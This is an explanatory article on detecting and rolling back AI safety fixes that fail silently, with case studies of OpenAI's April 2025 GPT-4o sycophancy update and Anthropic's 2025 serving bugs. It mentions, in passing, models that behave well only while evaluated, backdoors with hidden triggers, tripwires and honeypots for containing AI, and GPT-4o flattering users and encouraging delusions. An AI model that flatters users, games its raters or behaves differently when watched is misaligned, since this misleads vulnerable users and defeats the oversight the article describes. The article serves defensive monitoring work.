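# Detecting and rolling back AI safety fixes that fail without warning

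## Why some safety fixes fail without warning, and what can be done at runtime

A safety fix is any change that developers make to an AI model, or to the software and instructions around it, to stop an unwanted behaviour. In refusal training, for example, developers train the model further on examples in which it declines harmful requests. Other fixes include adjusting the reward signal (the score that training pushes the model to raise), adding a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation), and writing an ordinary software workaround. Developers mostly test a fix by running the inputs that used to produce the bad behaviour, and they release it once the behaviour no longer appears.

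Passing the tests is evidence that a fix works, but it does not explain why, and for many fixes to neural networks nobody knows why. So nobody can list in advance the conditions under which the fix would stop working. The remaining option is to use runtime defences, which are measures that act while the system is in use. They don't predict the failure, but at best they let the operator notice it early and withdraw the faulty version before it has done much harm.

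### Fixes that work without being understood

A safety fix can fail without warning when its developer doesn't know what it depends on. An engineer who tries to stop a mail server from passing on programs by blocking attachments whose names end in ".exe" can predict that the fix will fail when somebody renames a file. But suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with poisons, and it refuses all 1,000 test requests. The refusals might depend on the language of the request, its phrasing, the length of the conversation, or some pattern in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) that the next update will overwrite. The test doesn't show the developer which of these matter. If one that matters changes, the model will answer the question about poisons without crashing or logging an error.

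Some dependencies of this kind were discovered only after a failure. Safety training can wear off when someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data), and in 2025 engineers at Anthropic removed a workaround without knowing that it was masking a deeper bug. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. Their good behaviour had depended partly on runs being short, and existing evaluations had not captured the failures that appeared in longer runs.

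Safety can also depend on something outside the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents after release, describes a hypothetical company that caps the number of prompts customers can send per hour. After a long period of safe use, the company raises the cap because users ask for that. The old cap had forced home-made autonomous agents to stop several minutes into each hour, so raising it makes these agents practical. People then use them to destabilise a small country's government and to steal trade secrets, and the company learns of the misuse from journalists. The cap had been working as a safety measure, though nothing in the story suggests that the company thought of it as one.

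### Why more tests do not close the gap

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a fix fails on one request in a thousand, 1,000 randomly chosen tests will show no failures about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). It takes about 3,000 tests to bring that chance down to 5%. More testing solves this part of the problem, but it takes more resources.

But the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conditions of real use, and they never quite are. People write tests for the conditions they have thought of, so even a very large batch leaves out the conditions nobody thought of. For example, running a million more tests in English does little to establish how the model will behave in Zulu.

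O'Brien and colleagues gave several reasons to expect such gaps in pre-release assessments. The range of uses is too broad to cover. Some risks arise only when the model interacts with other systems, organisations or attackers, and some take time to develop. A deceptive model might recognise that it is being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ends. The system also changes after release, as people connect the model to new tools, wrap it in new agent software and find better ways of prompting it, and as the developer ships small updates that may not go through the full assessment.

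Ordinary testing is also bound to miss some faults. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Testers who don't know the trigger will see a normal model. OpenAI drew a general lesson from its own case, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." OpenAI was writing about its own product and had a paused deployment to explain, but the point also holds for ordinary software. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company ships changes to its services, starts from the premise that test environments differ from live ones and that some defects will get through.

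### Five defences that act after release

Anomaly detection flags inputs, outputs or activations that differ from a reference set of normal ones, and it needs no examples of the failure sought. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Anomaly detection is appealing for fixes that nobody understands, because the operator doesn't have to guess how the fix will fail. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built such a detector from 200 normal examples. It measures how far a new input's path through the network departs from those of the normal examples, and blocks the answer if the distance passes a threshold. An activation monitor is narrower. It is a small classifier that reads the activations and flags one named condition, such as a harmful request,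 and developers need examples of that condition to train it.

Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate, the share of normal cases the detector wrongly flags, can matter more to an operator. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and 10,000 of them are failures, a detector that catches every failure with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 110,000 requests a day, and about ten of every eleven flags will be false alarms.

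A canary prompt is a fixed test input that someone sends repeatedly to a live model to see whether its answers have changed. Because the input stays the same, any change in the answers must come from the system or from the randomness with which most models pick their words, and repeated sampling can distinguish the two. The method costs little to run and needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it too. Like testing before release, it only covers prompts that somebody thought of, but it also helps show when a fix stopped working. If a fix held on Monday and fails on Thursday, the operator can look for what changed between those days.

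Drift is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves, whether or not anyone intended it. Drift monitoring looks for it in live traffic, for instance in the share of requests the model refuses, the length of its answers or the rate of complaints. This covers whatever users do, including things no tester imagined. But users' behavior also changes, so a rise in refusals might mean that the model has changed or that more people are asking for things it should refuse. Google warns against judging a release by comparing the service before and after it, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. For a Monday release, for example, the comparison may be between a weekend and a working day.

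A staged rollout avoids much of that confusion by running the old and new versions side by side. The operator releases the change first to a small share of users or traffic, called the canary group, then to larger shares, with a check before each step. In Google's worked example, the new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic, so the service as a whole fails on 1%. This protects most users, but a 1% failure rate is easy to overlook among other errors, so the operator has to measure each version separately. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by Waze, the navigation app, that such releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That estimate is for ordinary software, where failures often show up as error codes or slow responses. A chatbot that has stopped refusing questions about poisons returns a quick, well-formed answer, which the server logs as a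 success, so catching this failure depends on how well the check between stages measures the chatbot's behaviour.

A second limit of staged rollout is that it only helps when a change by the operator causes the failure, which Google reports is how most of its own incidents start. If a fix fails because an outsider has found a new way around it, all users already have the vulnerable version, so the damage can't be limited to a small group.

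Rollback returns a system to an earlier version. It does not undo what the faulty version did, since users still have the answers it gave them. It also works only if an earlier version exists, still runs and was safe. Google describes one way to make rollback fast, which is to keep two complete copies of a service and redirect traffic from one to the other, but this takes twice the resources. If no good earlier version exists, developers can use other corrections that O'Brien and colleagues list, such as blocking particular users, limiting how much the model can produce per hour, removing features, prohibiting certain uses or shutting the model down. All of these measures, including rollback, require that the developer still controls access to the model, so a company cannot roll back a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

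The word "canary" comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than it affected people. It has three unrelated uses in AI, including the canary prompts and canary groups described above. The third is the "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that benchmark creators hide in their files so that developers can find the material and keep it out of training data. Canary strings play no part in runtime defence.

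### Tripwires

Detecting a failure helps only if it leads to action. A tripwire is a condition set in advance that triggers a planned response, such as a pause or a rollback. This takes the decision away from people who will have reasons to wait when the condition is met.

The term "tripwire" was used in computer security before it was used in AI safety. In September 1992, Gene Kim and a co-author completed the first version of Tripwire, a Unix program that alerts administrators when files have been added, deleted or modified. In writing on AI safety, the usual reference is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, places the idea at page 137 and summarises it as testing a system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. The test can concern the system's behaviour, its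 abilities or the content of its internal processes. Bostrom suggested adding "honeypots", temptations that a sound system would ignore, such as a fake network port wired to the off switch. He doubted that any tripwire would contain a full superintelligence, and recommended tripwires mainly for the development phase. He also saw that the human response was critical, because even a tripwire that works makes nobody safer if the managers switch the system back on after a token change.

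Policy writers have since used "tripwire" in a different sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) defines a tripwire as a capability that triggers a commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must take certain precautions. It pairs tripwires with very hard tests, such as whether a model can walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwires that matter for a failing fix instead concern what a deployed system has started doing.

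### Counting the failures before removal

How much a runtime defence is worth depends largely on how many failures reach users before the faulty version is gone. A simple product gives the number:

Failures before removal = requests per day × share of traffic exposed × failure rate × (days to detect + days to respond)

The days to detect, or detection delay, run from the first failure until the operator recognises it. The days to respond run from then until the faulty version is out of use. With 10 million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% and three days in total to detect and respond, exposing 1% of traffic causes 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 3 = 300 failures. Exposing all traffic causes 30,000. Google also treats damage as proportional to the traffic exposed, but acknowledges that this model is crude because it assumes an even load.

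The comparison overstates the benefit of small canary groups because it holds the three days constant, when lower exposure also slows detection. Suppose users report one failure in every hundred and the operator investigates after ten reports. Then 1,000 failures occur before the investigation starts, whatever the exposure. That takes about two and a half hours at full exposure and ten days at 1%. If the response takes one more day, the total is 11,000 failures at full exposure and 1,100 at 1%. The small group therefore reduces failures by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a hundred in the simple comparison, and the entire reduction comes from the response period. To do better, the operator needs to detect the fault without waiting for failures to accumulate, for example by using canary prompts or closely reading the canary group's outputs.

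If no check catches the fault during two days at 1% and the operator then releases the fix to everyone, the first full day adds 10,000 failures to the 200 that have already occurred.

The formula counts every failure equally, whether it is a rude answer or an agent breaking into another company's servers. Google notes that its own analysis leaves out the impact of incidents such as a data leak. Comparing incidents therefore requires knowing what the defence caught, how long after the first failure it did so, and what harm had already happened by then. It also requires knowing how many false alarms the defence raised, how long it delayed releases, how much computing power it used, and how much service it withheld from people who had done nothing wrong.

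## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a behaviour change found and rolled back in five days

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week because the chatbot had started to flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits the quirks of the people rating it instead of giving better answers. VentureBeat (2025) collected examples in which the chatbot said a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, and praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

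### How the update weakened an existing safeguard

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May, explains how the company builds these updates. Engineers train a base model on example answers and then run reinforcement learning. In this step, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The relative weights of the signals shape how the finished model behaves.

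Engineers test many small changes separately and combine the promising ones into a single update. The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher training data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

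A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If user ratings carry a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.725 overall and the flattering one 0.65, so training favours honesty. The two answers score equally when user ratings carry 40% of the weight. At half the weight, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, and training favours flattery. So two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight to user ratings would each pass a test alone but produce a sycophantic model when combined.

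The primary reward signal was in effect a safety fix against sycophancy, and it worked only while it had enough weight relative to the rest of the reward. It could stop working without anyone removing or editing it. If the problem came from the combined effect of the reward's components, testing each one separately could not reveal it.

This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company's post-mortem describes no experiment in which engineers retrained the model without one of the changes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler explanation. The teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are consistent, but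 it remains unclear how much the memory and data changes contributed.

### What each check before release measured

OpenAI ran several kinds of check on the update, and none of them stopped it.

The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. OpenAI later said these tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

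The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. A user who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan is neither malicious nor obviously in danger, so a model that flatters this user could pass them.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

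The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If the employees are right, part of the company had identified the failure before release, and better detection would have helped little unless it also changed the decision to release.

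Managers relied on the positive numbers from the evaluations and the user trial rather than on the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

### Why the trial with users favoured the faulty model

OpenAI ran the trial as an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing them with users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions this way. Users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, more than the others, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

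Training had already rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up. A test that counts thumbs-up can confirm that this training worked, but it can't show whether people like the model because it helps them or because it flatters them. More flattery would improve the test result, at least until people found it annoying. A larger test group helps when failures are rare, but here it would only have measured approval more precisely.

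Timing is also a problem because users rate answers within seconds, but the harm from bad encouragement may appear weeks later, after someone has quit a job or stopped taking medication. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

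The people most affected may be the least likely to complain. In March 2025, before the faulty update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were an early sign of trouble, but a satisfaction metric would count their writers as satisfied users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions and found that about 9.5% expressed serious concern about sycophancy, for example that it validates harmful thoughts. Other users welcomed the same behaviour and compared it to a therapist's technique.

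User ratings are still informative because, as OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In a commentary on the post-mortem, also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be training on the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Using ratings to find complaints is much less risky than training a model to maximise its ratings, because only training reinforces whatever behaviour wins approval.

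### From rollout to rollback, day by day

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April.** It completed the rollout. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced better memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive.
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April.** Staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, while users shared screenshots of absurd praise. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt.
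- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April.** Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would be complete for paying users later that day, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

Detection took about three days from the start of the rollout, and the response took another two. The detection delay is longer if counted from the A/B test, whose participants had already been talking to the faulty model.

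By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company has given no failure rate for those days, so nobody outside it can work out how many people got harmful answers. Even if only one weekly user in 10,000 received serious encouragement for a dangerous plan before the rollback, that would be 50,000 people. Finding and rolling back the change in five days was fast for a fault that no formal test had caught, but the full rollout took only about a day, so everyone had the new version for nearly all of that time.

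OpenAI had people looking for misuse of ChatGPT at the time, such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It therefore depended heavily on users noticing the fault and complaining in public, and they noticed because the flattery was crude. VentureBeat quoted a post by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, saying that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that agreed with its users a little too often, in measured language, might have stayed in service for months.

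### Why a prompt patch takes hours and a rollback takes a day

An engineer changes a system prompt by editing stored text, and new conversations start with the new version. The model's weights do not change.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both prompts from copies that a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Its replacement included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

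The patch was quick, but the first public explanation of it was wrong. An OpenAI employee wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase in that message wasn't the cause, and observers reported that it had been there since long before the update. The new instruction could still counteract some of the flattery, but the tendency was in the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for a later model, says that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than changes in training. The post-mortem says the patch mitigated "much of the negative impact" but gives no measurement. The patch was itself a hurried safety fix, and nobody has shown when it worked and when it didn't.

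To roll back a model, the operator has to load the saved weights of the old version into memory on every group of machines that serves the model. A machine can't answer users while it is switching, so the operator switches the machines in batches to keep the service running. It takes one batch out of use, loads the old version and checks that it runs properly before moving on to the next, while the other machines handle the traffic. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its procedure, but it said the rollback took around 24 hours "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues".

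When nobody understands a fault, an engineer who writes a new prompt has to guess which instruction will help. A rollback is slower, but it removes whatever the update introduced, including causes that nobody has identified. Using both made sense because the patch gave users some protection more than a day before the rollback reached the last of them. OpenAI lost only the other improvements in the update and about a day of engineering work on the switch.

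### What the rollback restored

OpenAI rolled back to the previous version, known internally as GG, which it had released on 27 March. Nobody had shown that GG was free of the same fault. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it launched GG either.

In its first statement, the company described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among these updates. According to their account, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding that had arrived with GG. An operator can only roll back whole versions, so OpenAI couldn't keep those gains while rolling back more of the flattery.

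There is little direct evidence of how sycophantic GG was. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked the chatbot one question, whether it thought the reporter was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports any human being a literal deity. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested GPT-4o in long simulated conversations in June and early July. They found that every model they studied from both companies, except OpenAI's o3, struggled with sycophancy to some degree. The worst cases, in which a model came to encourage apparent delusions, were especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. However, they used the API, the interface programmers use to access a model, and warned that their findings might not carry over to ChatGPT.

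Later tests in ChatGPT itself also suggest that the rollback left a substantial problem in place. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user in 14 scenarios involving conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and two research assistants graded every answer over 20 turns. GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) per turn as its successor, GPT-5. The sample is small, and the two graders agreed only moderately. The tests also took place after GPT-5 came out in August, so the version of GPT-4o may have differed from GG.

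The evidence of harm is more serious but harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one filed by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The lawsuits are allegations, and the journalists' collection of cases has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway or attribute them to a particular version of the model.

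*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has similar limits. It examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose conversations had gone wrong in this way. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, but it was the default model for much of 2025, so it would make up a large share of almost any ChatGPT logs from that period.

Still, these reports change how OpenAI's five-day response should be judged. OpenAI quickly removed the version that embarrassed it, but the version it restored remained the default until August, and most of the reports of harm from that spring and summer cannot be attributed to the withdrawn update.

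### What OpenAI changed, and whether it helped

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase, and describe known limitations when it announces updates.

One later incident suggests that automated detection can work when the operator measures the right thing. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. According to its release notes, automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags, a signal they could count. In a later incident, which wasn't a safety failure, OpenAI took 25 days to reverse an unintended change. On 10 January 2026 it lowered a setting that controls GPT-5.2's thinking time, and it restored the setting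 on 4 February.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, scoring its answers on conversations resembling real ones and using the score as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a model trained on a sycophancy score is likely to do well on similar tests. But the comparison by Kirgis and colleagues supports the direction of the change, as does an evaluation by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI updated the model again in October 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims that the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

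The problem shrank but did not disappear. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back against the user, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* also found sycophancy in its GPT-5 conversations. The Stanford team mainly criticised the model for missing harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The improvement is also better evidence about GPT-5's training than about the new release process, because no published case shows the sycophancy evaluation stopping an update before launch. The new fix is a reward signal, like the old one, so other signals could weaken its influence on the model. OpenAI now has a test that could reveal if that happens.

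OpenAI also still has commercial reasons to raise user approval. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users before the end of the year.

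## Claude's serving bugs of 2025 and Claude Code's regressions of 2026: what small test groups missed

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give worse answers. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had a similar effect. These failures affected quality rather than safety, with users getting broken code and stray Thai characters. They are relevant here because Anthropic published detailed accounts of both episodes, including how its canary groups, evaluations and rollbacks performed. One of the 2025 faults also began when engineers removed a fix without knowing everything it did.

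### A workaround that hid a second bug

When Claude writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random according to these probabilities. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, which excludes the many unlikely ones that would turn the text into nonsense.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this step went wrong on TPUs, the Google chips that serve part of Claude's traffic. In December 2024, engineers discovered that the system sometimes excluded the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero it should always choose the most probable one, so excluding it changes the answer. The engineers deployed a workaround for this case.

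The engineers traced the cause in August 2025. Claude computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the chips work natively with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4003, for example, round to the same 16-bit number but stay distinct at 32 bits. If one operation used the rounded numbers and another used the finer ones, they could pick different tokens as the most probable, and the token that really was the most probable could disappear.

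In late August Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed this mismatch. The engineers also removed the December workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, Claude's software found the most probable tokens with approximate top-k, an operation that accepts small errors among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations, the compiled operation returned completely wrong results.

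This bug was hard to reproduce because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough that the company accepted the small loss of efficiency.

The engineers knew why they had needed the workaround, but they didn't know everything it did. They could have deployed the rewrite first and removed the workaround later. The deeper bug would still have appeared, but its timing would have pointed to the removal.

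A test before release might also have caught it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single components) and objected that Anthropic's remedy was mostly to run more evaluations of the whole model. His criticism has some force, because exact top-k gives the right answer, so a program could have compared the two operations on many inputs without anyone judging Claude's writing. But the test would have needed the right batch sizes and configurations, and it might still have missed a bug this erratic. Most safety fixes, such as refusal training, have no equivalent of exact top-k to compare against.

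### Two other faults in the same weeks

On 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude model, began going to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (how the system spreads requests across servers) sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

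About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small error rate can affect many people when each of them makes many requests. At 0.8% per request, someone who makes 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of hitting the fault at least once. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, and some users were affected more than others.

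The remaining fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally corrupted Claude's output by giving a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

Anthropic hasn't published the exact day on which it recognised each fault, but it must have done so by the time it deployed a repair:

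| Fault | Introduced | Recognised no later than | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September | New routing logic from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | 28 August on Opus 4.1, 2 September on Sonnet 4 | Rollback on the same dates |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | 4 September on Haiku 3.5, 12 September on Opus 3 | Rollback on the same dates |

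The first rollback was fairly quick. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* reproduces Anthropic's notice that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, until the early morning of 28 August. The symptoms and dates match the output corruption, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. The compiler bug likewise stayed on Opus 3 for eight days after Anthropic's rollback on Haiku 3.5. When an operator rolls back one model at a time, other models stay exposed while it works out which ones the fault affects. Anthropic eventually rolled back the sampling change on Sonnet 4 too, although it had been unable to reproduce the compiler bug there.

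### Why detection took weeks

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic first described the routing error on 9 September in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), where it also credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

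Scepticism about such reports was reasonable. Willison said that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. People also notice bad answers more once they have read that others are getting them. An operator that investigated every wave of complaints would spend much of its time looking for problems that didn't exist.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, it might write a line with a syntax error, run the program, read the error message and correct the line. Claude would still pass a test that grades the finished program, but the user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens.

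Another reason was dilution. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and fail 20 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 points. A single run of a programming evaluation is far too noisy to detect that. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several AI agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. With identical settings, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, because rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce small differences. Two runs usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then went on to different solutions.

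The evaluations could also miss the routing error if they did not go through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run tests continuously on its production systems.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers who suspected a fault often couldn't see the bad answers they needed to reproduce it. Looser rules would probably have shortened the detection delay, but they would have reduced privacy for every user, most of whom never had a problem. Anthropic kept the rules and promised better tools for investigating the reports that users do submit.

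The faults also overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so no single cause fit all the complaints. The routing error, for instance, peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance.

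### How large a canary group has to be

Anthropic deploys changes to small canary groups first, but it hasn't published how large they were in 2025 or what it measured in them. We can still use some arithmetic to estimate what such a group could have detected.

In its first weeks, the routing error affected 0.8% of requests. If anyone who looks at an affected answer can recognise the failure, a group of about 375 requests has a 95% chance of revealing a fault this rare at least once, by the same calculation as for tests before release (the chance of missing it is 0.992 to the power of 375, or about 5%).

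Now suppose that the only signal is complaints. Users complain about 5% of answers even when nothing is wrong, and every affected request also draws a complaint. The complaint rate then rises from 5% to 5.76%, because 5% of the affected requests would have drawn a complaint anyway. No single complaint proves anything, so the operator has to compare the canary group with a control group on the old version. The usual approximation for the size of each group is:

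Requests per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the normal complaint rate (0.05) and p₂ is the rate with the fault (0.0576). The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the significance level), and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the fault if it exists (the statistical power). The test needs about 14,000 requests per group, nearly 40 times as many as when each failure is recognisable.

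A large service that receives 10 million requests a day and sends 1% to the canary group would still collect 14,000 requests in under three and a half hours. But most people who get a mediocre answer don't report it. If only one affected request in ten draws an extra complaint, each group needs about 1.3 million requests, which would take the same canary group 13 days to collect. At that point the operator would do better to improve the signal than to enlarge the group. For example, after its output corruption bug, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters, which make each such failure recognisable if the bug returns.

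Complaints are likely to be an even weaker signal when a safety fix fails, because someone who asks for help making a poison and gets it has no reason to complain.

These calculations also assume that requests are independent, but sticky routing breaks that assumption. If each conversation has 20 requests and all of them go to the same server, the operator needs about 375 conversations, or 7,500 requests, for a 95% chance of including at least one affected conversation.

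A test group of any size will miss a fault if it never meets the conditions that trigger it. The compiler bug could appear only on TPUs, so a canary group on other chips would have missed it no matter how many requests it handled. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a different problem, because it measured approval and the fault was flattery, which users can approve of. A load balancing change made the routing error twenty times as common more than three weeks after the error began. An operator that uses canary groups only for new models and new code would not have tested that change.

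### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code is a harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it instructions, supplies files, runs commands and manages the record of the conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in this layer:

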